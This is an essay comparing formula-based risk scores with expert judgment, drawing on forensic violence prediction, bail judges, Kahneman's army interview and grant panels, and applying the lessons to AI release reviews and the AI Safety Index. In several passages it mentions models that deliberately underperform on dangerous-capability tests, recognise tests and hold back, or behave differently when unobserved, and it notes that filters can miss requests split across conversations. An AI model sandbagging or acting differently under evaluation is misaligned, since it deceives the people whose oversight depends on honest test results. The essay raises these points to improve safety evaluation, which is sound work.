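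Several of the flaws favored the instruments. Most of the unaided judgments came from real practice, where a clinician who expects violence tries to prevent it and may make her prediction wrong by doing so. Researchers scored the instruments only for study, so nobody acted on the results. In nine of the ten studies that compared clinicians with a research formula, the researchers had not tested the formula on new people. In earlier work, Mossman found an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.89 for formulas tested on the people they were fitted to, and 0.71 on new people.

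The same research group then made the missing comparison between instruments and unaided judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered review that included only studies that tested both methods directly. Across 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments, total scores on the instruments predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did. The result held after accounting for risk of bias and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring outcomes.

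This confirms Meehl's general finding in a field where the evidence had been poor. With so many judgments, though, even a modest gap would be statistically significant. Most of the older reviews put the AUC of unaided judgment between about 0.56 and 0.64, while violence instruments usually score around 0.7, which gives a rough idea of the gap's size. The 2025 result is also about total scores, so it does not show that a guided assessor's verdict is more accurate than an unaided one.

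Nobody has established why instruments help. Viljoen and her colleagues suggested in 2021 that they may direct assessors to the right facts, weight those facts better, or reduce the influence of first impressions. Feedback may also affect how well people predict compared with instruments. In 2018 Dressel and Farid gave untrained people online short descriptions of real defendants and told them after each guess whether they had been right. These people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial instrument. When Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise without feedback in 2020, the instruments were clearly more accurate than the people.

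### Scores against guided judgment

Scores and guided judgment look about equally accurate when both are designed for violence. Ogonah and colleagues pooled independent tests on patients leaving forensic hospitals and found an AUC of 0.69 for both the VRAG and version 2 of the HCR-20. The HCR-20's ten historical items alone had an AUC of 0.72. The difference is not reliable, but the result suggests that the other ten items add little to prediction.

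Researchers often test the HCR-20 by adding up its ratings, which turns it into a score, so an AUC equal to that of a scored instrument does not necessarily support the assessor's final judgment. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies found that guided judgment matched scores particularly when researchers used the assessors' final ratings instead of the sums.

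For sexual offending, the evidence favors scores. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 118 studies and more than 45,000 offenders in which scores were the most accurate, followed by guided judgment and then unaided opinion. The scores became less accurate when assessors were allowed to adjust them.

Some of these figures are probably too high. Singh, Grann and Fazel found in 2013 that studies reported about twice the predictive validity when a designer of the instrument was among the authors (as recounted by Palo Alto University). None of the 25 studies with a designer as author disclosed the conflict of interest. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias, and only one of the 50 reported whether predicted rates matched actual ones. *The predictive performance of criminal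 risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) also found inflated results in small studies and in those that developers had co-written. An AI company that reports how well its own review protocol works has the same conflict of interest as these developers.

If the two instruments are equally accurate, the choice between them depends on what else the assessment has to do. Tom's hospital could use the VRAG to estimate his risk as a percentage, or the HCR-20 to identify problems it can address, for example by finding him another flat.

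### What a flag is worth

In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012), Fazel, Singh and colleagues combined data from 73 samples, totaling 24,847 people from 13 countries. They covered nine common instruments, some based on scores and others on guided judgment, and found no sign that either type predicted better. They counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged.

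Of the people flagged for violence, a median of 41% went on to commit a violent offense. Of those not flagged, 91% did not.

These figures depend on how common violence was. In the median sample 32% of people became violent, so a flag raised the estimated risk only to 41%, while a low rating cut it to 9%. The instruments flagged 92% of those who became violent but cleared only 36% of those who did not. Out of 1,000 people, they would flag about 730, of whom about 435 would not become violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the instruments were good for screening out people at low risk and that courts and hospitals should not detain or release anyone on a rating alone.

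The value of a flag falls as the event gets rarer. Consider a much better test, which catches 90% of the cases that will end badly (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that won't (its specificity). If one case in 1,000 ends badly, the chance that an alarm is true is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.001}{0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.999}\approx0.0089$$

or just under 1%. Among 100,000 cases the test would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and raise 9,990 false alarms. The same test gives very different results at other base rates.

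| Base rate | Chance that an alarm is true | Chance that a cleared case ends badly |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 81% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 1 in 890 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 90,000 |

If it were applied to AI releases, and one frontier model in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe, a company that reviews ten models a year would get about one false alarm a year and review a catastrophic model about once a century. Its staff would soon expect alarms to be false and be tempted to raise the threshold.

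Ignoring the alarms could still be a terrible mistake. An alarm raises the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 112. If withholding a flagged model would prevent the catastrophe, the company should withhold it whenever the catastrophe would be more than 112 times as bad as withholding. If the catastrophe would be more than about 9,000 times as bad, the company should withhold even a model that passes, because a pass still leaves a risk of 1 in 9,000. The test can therefore change the right decision only when the ratio is between 112 and 9,000. For harms on the scale of a pandemic, many people would put the ratio far above 9,000, and then passing a test this accurate could not justify a release.

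More tests help if their errors are independent, in which case three such alarms in a row would raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 42%. But tests of the same model are often wrong together. A model that deliberately underperforms on one dangerous-capability test will probably do so on the next, so three passes from it would be little more informative than one.

Nobody can measure how accurate such a test is, either. It would have to raise a false alarm on fewer than one harmless model in 1,100 for even half its alarms to be true at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Showing that with reasonable confidence would require testing more than 3,000 harmless models without a false alarm, and far fewer frontier models exist. The base rate is also unknown, and the table shows that a tenfold error in it changes the odds that an alarm is true about tenfold.

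Companies can avoid some of this by scoring something more common than a catastrophe, such as whether a model can already help a novice build a weapon. Several recent models may have that ability, and testers can check whether they do. Most capability thresholds work this way. Reviewers still have to argue from mechanisms and safeguards about how the ability could lead to a catastrophe, much as an HCR-20 assessor does when she writes down how Tom might become violent again.

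### The side that pays

A fixed list of items does not guarantee neutral ratings. In an experiment for *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and the others for the defense.

The setup was realistic. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts took a two-day workshop on the instruments in return for paid work on what they thought was a large batch of sex-offender cases. Weeks later they met a real attorney and scored the same four files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* adds that the attorney gave only a 15-minute pep talk, suited to the side that had supposedly hired the expert, and then left.

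The experts on the prosecution side tended to give higher risk scores. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time. Some experts did not favor the side paying them. Because the researchers chose which side each expert worked for, the gap can't be explained by lawyers hiring sympathetic experts.

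One of the two instruments was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which raters judge 20 traits, such as lack of remorse, for a total of up to 40 points. Raters for the prosecution gave scores averaging about three points higher than those from raters for the defense in each of the three main cases. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, a sex-offender risk score based mostly on countable facts such as age and earlier convictions.

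Even when a score is based on countable facts, bias can enter when experts interpret it. Experts who use the Static-99R must choose which group of past offenders to compare a score with, and this choice affects the reoffending rate they report. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a study by Chevalier and colleagues, which found signs that experts reported and interpreted scores in ways that favored the side that had hired them.

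AI reviewers have much stronger ties than the day's fee and short talk in Murrie's study. Many are employees of the developer, some own shares in it, and outside evaluators may depend on it for access and future work. Items that call for an impression, such as "follows most best practices", are the most open to this pressure. Counts, such as how many of 50 attack attempts succeeded, are less open to it, but someone still has to decide how many successes are too many. A regulator could measure the effect by copying Murrie's design, giving the same test results to reviewers who believe they work for the developer and to others who believe they work for the government.

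### Whether an instrument changes decisions

An accurate score is useful only if somebody acts on it. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) covers 22 studies of courts and agencies that had adopted an instrument, with 1,444,499 people in total. On average, the odds of being locked up were 37% lower with an instrument than without one, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower.

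Neither result held without the studies at high risk of bias. Most of the 22 studies compared the years before and after adoption, when incarceration was falling across the United States anyway. Several places introduced other measures to keep young people out of detention at the same time.

Individual results varied. At six sites that adopted instruments for young offenders, custody fell at two, stayed about the same at three and rose at one. In Kentucky, pretrial release rose by 4% after a law made the instrument mandatory, then returned to its usual level. The only randomized study, in Philadelphia in the 1980s, found no change in the overall use of pretrial detention, although courts became more likely to release lower-risk defendants. All the instruments seem to have left officials some discretion, such as the option to override the result.

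A company that adopts a scored protocol for its releases could find out whether the protocol makes any difference by having each of its leaders write down, before seeing a model's score, what they would decide without it.

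## Bail judges and army interviewers: when judgment improves on a score

Officials who use a risk score can usually overrule it. The best-known argument for letting them is Meehl's broken-leg example. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, so a formula that includes only this habit predicts that he will go this Friday. Someone who has just seen him break his leg knows that he won't.

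Overruling the formula makes sense here because the broken leg is decisive, rare and missing from the formula. It cuts the chance that Glotz goes to the movies from 90% to almost nothing. A headache that cut the chance to 70% wouldn't justify changing the prediction, since he would still probably go. If the formula already included injuries, lowering the estimate again would count the leg twice. Rarity matters because there are too few records of moviegoers with broken legs to give the injury a weight. If the injury were common, it would make sense to add it to the formula.

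An observer can easily treat too many things as broken legs. Suppose Glotz breaks a leg before one Friday in 100. An observer notices, but also predicts that he will stay at home on 19 other Fridays because he looks tired or has papers to grade. If those things make no difference to Glotz, the observer is right about the leg but wrong on about 17 of the other 19 Fridays. The formula alone would be right on 90 Fridays out of 100, and the observer's corrections would reduce that to about 75.

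Real observers have understandable reasons for making this mistake. Every case has dozens of details that the formula leaves out, and any of them can look important. In *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, an Alliance for Decision Education interview, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that people often reach a conclusion first and then construct reasons to fit it. Observers may also never learn that they were wrong. For example, a judge who jails a harmless man because of his manner won't see that he would have behaved well if released.

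At the end of his 1954 book, in a passage that Recht quotes, Meehl proposes checking how often a clinician is right when claiming that a case is different, and ignoring the clinician if the formula still does better.

### Bail judges who overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, carried out this kind of check on 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime.

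The judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. The scores come from adding up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The report recommends detaining anyone with the top score for new crime, about 16% of defendants. It also includes details that do not affect the scores, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from the pretrial officer. Judges generally decide from the report before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

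Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the people recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release.

Comparing the judges' raw misconduct rates would not show whether these overrides helped. A lenient judge releases riskier people and may see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at telling defendants apart. Angelova and her colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate:

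$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is what the rate would have been if she had released the same share of defendants but chosen those with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the score does gets a difference of zero, however many she releases. A negative difference means her ranking was better than the score's.

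Nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's shift system, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release almost everybody below a given score. For defendants below that score, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that score went free. They repeated this for each cutoff.

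About 90% of the judges did worse than the score. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The 90% figure barely changed when the researchers extrapolated more cautiously (at least 87%) or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society (91%).

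The judges were jailing many of the wrong people. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they held would have committed misconduct. The 9% is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change it by about six points.

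### What the better judges did

About 10% of the judges did better than the score. Luck does not seem to explain this, because judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants. Experience, sex, race, politics and legal training did not distinguish them. Only police work did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

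The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges said they considered mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses and too little to the pretrial officer's warnings. They also demanded cash bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to require drug treatment or counseling. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no measurable drop in misconduct.

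Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are only suggestive. They could not confidently identify individual good judges, so their "high-skill" group contains every judge whose chance of being worse than the score was below 90%. Some of those judges were probably a little worse than the score.

The better judges' advantage also doesn't look much like spotting broken legs. Mental illness, addiction and poverty are common among defendants, and a clerk could record them. If they predict misconduct, the city could add them to the score, which would probably erase some of the better judges' lead. The city could then use overrides to find other items the score lacks.

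Other studies mostly agree that overrides do harm. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and her colleagues, found in 2018 that hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no basis in measurable differences between patients. Finkelstein and colleagues found a possible exception in doctors and their close relatives, who follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

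Judges may also follow a score for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied courts where bail judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, and she suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge can point to the recommendation if a release goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. An AI company that follows its protocol only while regulators and reporters are watching may likewise gain little from it.

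### The army interview

Kahneman met the same problem in 1955 as a lieutenant in the Israeli army, when his superiors asked him to design an interview for combat recruits. The existing interviewers chatted with each recruit for about 15 minutes and then predicted how well he would do. According to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), the correlation between their predictions and the recruits' performance a few months later was zero.

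Kahneman, who had just read Meehl's book, chose six traits and wrote a set of factual questions for each. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which he wrote with two colleagues, lists the traits as sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what people then called "masculine pride". Interviewers had to score one trait before going on to the next, and they hated it. One told him, "You are turning us into robots." As a compromise, Kahneman let them close their eyes after they finished all six ratings and rate how good a soldier the recruit would be.

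The new interview predicted performance much better than the old one. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes rating was as accurate as the average of the six scores, and it added information the scores lacked. The army combined the two in its final score, and nearly seven decades later he believed it was still using the interview. He gives no correlation for the new version, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

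Two ratings that are equally good can be better together. If each has a correlation of $r$ with later performance and they have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their average has a correlation of

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

with performance. For example, if $r$ is 0.30 and $\rho$ is 0.60, the average reaches about 0.34. If the final impression only repeated the six scores, $\rho$ would be 1 and there would be no gain.

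Kahneman thinks the order of the steps was essential. In an ordinary interview, he says, people form an impression within minutes and spend the remaining time justifying it. His interviewers could give a general opinion only after making six separate judgments based on factual answers.

The army did not test this explanation on its own. The new interview changed the questions, the scoring and the order together, and no comparison group used the same questions with the overall impression first, so the order may account for much of the gain or only a little. The interviewer's presence may not have mattered much. Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982), in *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, found that a questionnaire given to groups of Israeli recruits predicted their results in basic training about as well as the individual interview did. They recommended the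 questionnaire because it was cheaper.

Army interviewers' impressions were added to the score and could change it only by a limited amount, but a bail judge could disregard the score completely. This difference also matters in the lens model, where an impression is worth adding to the formula at a much smaller $C$ than is required for it to replace the formula.

The *MIT Sloan* article applies the army method to company decisions such as acquisitions. The team preparing the deal ends each chapter of its report with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence favors the deal, regardless of how much the topic matters. Board members go through the ratings one at a time and make no general comments until they have finished. They may stop early if they discover a broken leg, such as accounting fraud. Then they discuss the whole deal and vote.

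The article advises boards not to give the ratings explicit weights, partly because executives reject formulas that leave no room for intuition. This makes the method easier for executives to accept, but it drops the army's fixed rule for combining ratings. The evidence for the company version is thin. Members of one venture capital firm said it saved time and led to several better decisions, and the article expected that measuring the effects would take years.

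### People and algorithms deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combining people with algorithms. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

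Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. This second comparison slightly favors the better one, because it was picked after the results were known and some of its lead will be luck. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

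The pattern is clear in one set of experiments from the review, which used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy on two different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That fits the bail study, where most judges predicted less well than the score and made results worse by overriding it. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

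The experiments varied widely, and the AI systems in them are now old. Today's models are much stronger, so there are probably more tasks where the AI does better alone and giving a human the final say would reduce accuracy. The reviewers suggest deciding in advance which parts of a task the human and the AI should each do. Only three of the experiments tried that, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to count as a finding.

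In an AI deployment review, nobody knows whether the protocol or the expert panel is better on its own at predicting catastrophe, so a company can't simply choose the better one. The safer lesson from these experiments is that a panel will probably do better with a score than without one. If the panel is worse than the score, though, letting it overrule the score will lose some of the benefit.

### Broken legs in an AI review

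In an AI review, a broken leg is a fact that no item in the protocol covers but that would settle the question almost by itself. Suppose a model gets a reassuringly low score on a bioweapons test, and an engineer then discovers that a software fault was cutting off its answers halfway. The reviewers should ignore that score, as they should if they find transcripts in which the model recognized the test and deliberately held back. A broken leg can also favor release, for example if a model scored alarmingly high only because the test's answers were in its training data.

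Many other reasons for an override would fail Meehl's conditions. A reviewer's impression that the model seems sensible in conversation is hardly decisive. The model's safeguards may be strong, but if the protocol already rates safeguards, an override based on them would count them twice. A faulty test is a good reason for an override the first time, but if it turns up in three reviews out of five, it is no longer rare, and the company should add a check for it to the protocol.

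A company could find out whose overrides help by keeping a log. Before the panel discusses a case, each member would write down the score's recommendation, whether they would depart from it, and the fact that justifies any departure. They would also make a forecast that someone can check within months, such as the chance that outside testers will get past the cyber safeguards within 90 days of release. The company would derive a forecast from the protocol too and later compare the two. Members who agree with the score need to forecast as well, or the log will cover only cases where somebody felt strongly.

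It would take a while to learn much from this. Suppose a member's forecast beats the protocol's 70% of the time when they disagree. Telling that member apart from someone who wins half the time by luck would take around 37 disagreements, by a standard calculation that allows a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of missing real skill. With five disagreements per member per release, that would take eight releases if the forecasts were independent. Forecasts about the same model often go wrong together, so it would take more than eight.

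The log should also let readers distinguish skill from strictness, as the bail study did. A reviewer who wants extra safeguards on every model will be right about each one that later causes trouble. If another reviewer flags three models out of ten, her choices should be compared with the three that the protocol scored as riskiest.

Nobody sees what a withheld model would have done after release, just as nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done. Bail researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because similar cases were randomly assigned to dozens of judges. A company with one panel and a few models a year can't do that, but it could keep testing the models it withholds and check reviewers' forecasts against the results. This would show whether a reviewer is good at predicting what models can do and how their safeguards fail, though not whether the reviewer is good at predicting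 catastrophes.

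## Grant panels and the AI Safety Index: what discussion adds to independent ratings

A bail judge decides alone, but a company's review panel has several members. It can average their opinions or let them talk until they more or less agree. These two methods affect the members' mistakes differently.

### What happens to the errors

Suppose a model's true risk is 60 on a scale of 100, and five reviewers working alone score it 45, 55, 60, 70 and 75. Their scores are off by 9 points on average, but the average of their scores is 61 because the low and high errors mostly cancel out.

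Now suppose all five relied on a summary that left out a failed safety test, so that each of them scored the model 20 points lower. Their average is 41, which misses by 19. Fifty more reviewers with the same summary would probably land near 41 too. If $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of the errors that reviewers make independently and $\sigma_s$ the typical size of the error they share, the typical error of an average of $n$ reviewers is

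$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}}$$

If reviewers' individual errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ = 12 and the error they share has one of $\sigma_s$ = 6, the typical error of their average rating is about 13 with one reviewer, 8 with five and 6.2 with fifty. Adding reviewers can't bring it below 6, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

Discussion can remove a shared error if one member knows better. A member who has seen the failed test can tell the other four, while averaging would give her score only a fifth of the weight. But discussion can also spread one person's error to the rest of the panel. Suppose the reviewer who said 45 speaks first, and the others each move halfway toward him. The scores become 45, 50, 52.5, 57.5 and 60. The spread halves from 30 points to 15, but the average is now 53, which is off by 7 instead of 1.

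### Four panels and 25 grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its research money on the advice of panels of scientists. Three members read each application closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discusses the better-scoring half of the applications. After each discussion, the three members announce their scores and the whole panel scores the application. The average of the panel's scores, multiplied by ten, largely determines who gets funded.

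Grant panel meetings are confidential, so a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison recreated them. It recruited experienced NIH reviewers, hired a retired NIH official to run the process, and gave different reviewers the same 25 cancer research applications with the names changed.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) examined the comments and scores that reviewers produced independently. It found no agreement among them, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

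The test was hard because all 25 applications had eventually won funding, 16 of them at the first attempt, and reviewers agree more easily about bad work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the weaker ones but only 33% to 35% of the best. A panel on AI releases might likewise agree quickly about a plainly dangerous model but split over models that pass the obvious checks.

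*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) then followed 42 reviewers through four panel meetings and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The within-panel figures are averages across the four panels.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
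| Before discussion, only those discussed later | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| After discussion, the three assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| After discussion, the whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion brought the members of each panel much closer to agreement, but it did not make the four panels agree, so an applicant's result still depended on which panel got the application.

Discussion may have pushed the panels apart. On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 points to 1.3, a change just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The drop in agreement between panels from 0.231 to −0.052 is weaker evidence, because the first figure covers all applications and the second only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications, agreement was about zero both before and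 after discussion.

One application, given the pseudonym Molloy, shows how this can happen. In two of the panels, the assigned reviewers began with the same average score, 3.0. In one of these, the three reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then said that the concerns were serious and that "four is a very high score", and all three changed to 5. That panel's final score was 50, and the other panel's was 30. The chair was commenting on what a 4 means, which NIH leaves reviewers to judge. In another meeting, a reviewer defended his 4 as a way of encouraging the applicants to try again.

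Pier and colleagues counted 71 exchanges about the meaning of scores. Panels whose members challenged each other's scores more often also changed more scores, but how often reviewers explained their own scores was barely related to how often scores changed. With only four meetings, these patterns are no more than a hint. NIH's format adds to the pressure, since members who want to score outside the range set by the assigned reviewers have to say so. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the publicly announced scores as anchoring everyone else's.

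Single reviewers had an alpha of 0.084. Averaging ratings in groups of three raised it to 0.231, close to the roughly 0.22 that the standard formula for averaged ratings gives. By the same formula, reaching an alpha of 0.80 would take about 44 independent reviewers per application.

Evidence from other funders is mostly similar. In a Finnish experiment that Pier and colleagues cite, two randomly assigned panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. An exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships both before and after discussion. It attributes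 this partly to the strength of most proposals, which can inflate raw agreement.

Choosing reviewers differently may not reduce disagreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small effects for the factors it tested, which included reviewers' experience and expertise. Explaining the scale looks more promising. In *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), professors of public health who watched a short training video agreed more than colleagues who had not, and this held for both novice and experienced reviewers. They were scoring short summaries, though, which is easier than scoring full applications.

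None of these studies shows which panel was right, because nobody knows how good the rejected research would have been. Some disagreement is also useful because, as *Registered report protocol* points out, reviewers with different expertise should notice different things. The problem in the NIH panels is that reviewers spent part of the discussion on the scores, and each panel settled on its own meaning for them.

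### Estimating before talking

Several procedures try to let experts exchange information while limiting the pressure to conform. The oldest is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and a coordinator sends them a summary of everyone's answers without names, so nobody knows which answer came from the most senior person. They then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied the method to AI risks with 272 experts from several countries.

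Experts in a Delphi panel may still agree only because they saw the group's median and drifted toward it. Filling the panel with language models makes shared errors worse. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reviews attempts to do this, including one where the models' ratings correlated moderately with people's but leaned positive. Averaging a thousand copies of one model would not remove that lean, because every copy would share it.

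The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a group conversation. Each expert first looks into the question alone and writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies within that range. The group then sees all the answers and discusses the differences, but doesn't have to reach a consensus. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and a coordinator averages them.

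In 2018 Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 people at random into eight groups, collected their estimates remotely, and later compared them with what happened. The pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones. Both improved in the second round, partly because the discussion had cleared up what the questions meant.

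Discussion did better here than in the grant studies, probably because of the study design. The reef questions had answers that could later be checked, so the groups could not invent their own meaning for a number. Participants made their final estimates privately. Hemming's team also measured accuracy, while Pier's could measure only agreement.

### A release decision, step by step

The mediating assessments protocol is Kahneman's adaptation of the army interview for companies, and it leaves the overall verdict until last. Here is how it might work for an imaginary model called Tern.

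1. **Choosing the questions.** Before anyone has seen Tern's test results, the company's safety lead writes down five questions. How much could Tern help a novice make a biological weapon? Could it break into a well-defended network? How well do its filters stand up to outside attackers? Does it behave the same way when it seems to think nobody is watching? How fast could the company spot misuse and stop it? Choosing early keeps people from picking the questions that Tern happens to do well on.
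2. **Separate chapters.** Five teams each answer one question without reading the others' drafts, so a frightening hacking result can't color the chapter on filters. Each chapter ends with a rating that compares Tern with the company's last ten models, such as "riskier than eight of them". "Moderate risk" would mean something different to every reader.
3. **Private ratings, then talk.** A panel of five takes the chapters one at a time, using IDEA's two rounds. For the filters, members estimate how many of 100 attempts by skilled attackers would succeed. They write 4, 5, 6, 10 and 40, which average 13. The member who wrote 40 explains that the testers sent every request in a single message, and that in her own trials the filters often missed requests split over several conversations. The second estimates are 30, 30, 35, 35 and 40, which average 34.
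4. **The overall verdict.** The chair puts the five ratings side by side, and only now may members say whether they would release Tern. Each writes down "release", "restrict" or "withhold" with a reason, and then they discuss it and vote.

Averaging the first estimates for the filters would have hidden what the fifth member knew. If she had instead misread a chart, the group would probably have found the mistake in the same discussion, and she would have lowered her estimate of 40.

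In the protocol's second step, the five teams don't talk to each other, but they can still share an error if they all use the same test software or all believe the same claim by the training team. Tern might also have recognized the tests and behaved well in all of them. The company could ask one team to work from different evidence, such as an outside evaluator's results, so that at least one chapter does not depend on the same source as the others.

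No one has tested the whole procedure on AI releases, though the army interview and the IDEA trials support parts of it.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known expert panel on AI safety grades companies rather than single releases. Its grades appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators range from scores on public safety benchmarks to whether a company has a whistleblowing policy.

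Institute staff gather the evidence, mostly from public documents, and add answers from a survey that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance scholar Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert grades the domains in their area of expertise from A to F and decides how much each indicator counts. The staff average the grades within each domain and then average the six domains. The staff follow rules when they gather evidence and combine grades, while the experts use their judgment to grade the companies and weight the indicators.

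The published method describes reviewers reading the sheets and sending in grades, with no mention of a meeting. If they work separately, the Index is close to a pure average of their grades. This avoids the conformity of the grant panels, but no colleague can correct a grader who has misread the evidence.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 points out of 4.3, ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). The institute stresses that no company got more than a C+. That depends on rounding down, since a B− starts at 2.7 and Anthropic missed it by 0.04. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table and a C+ in the text next to it. The gap between Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) is too small to mean anything, because one reviewer could reverse it by changing a single domain grade.

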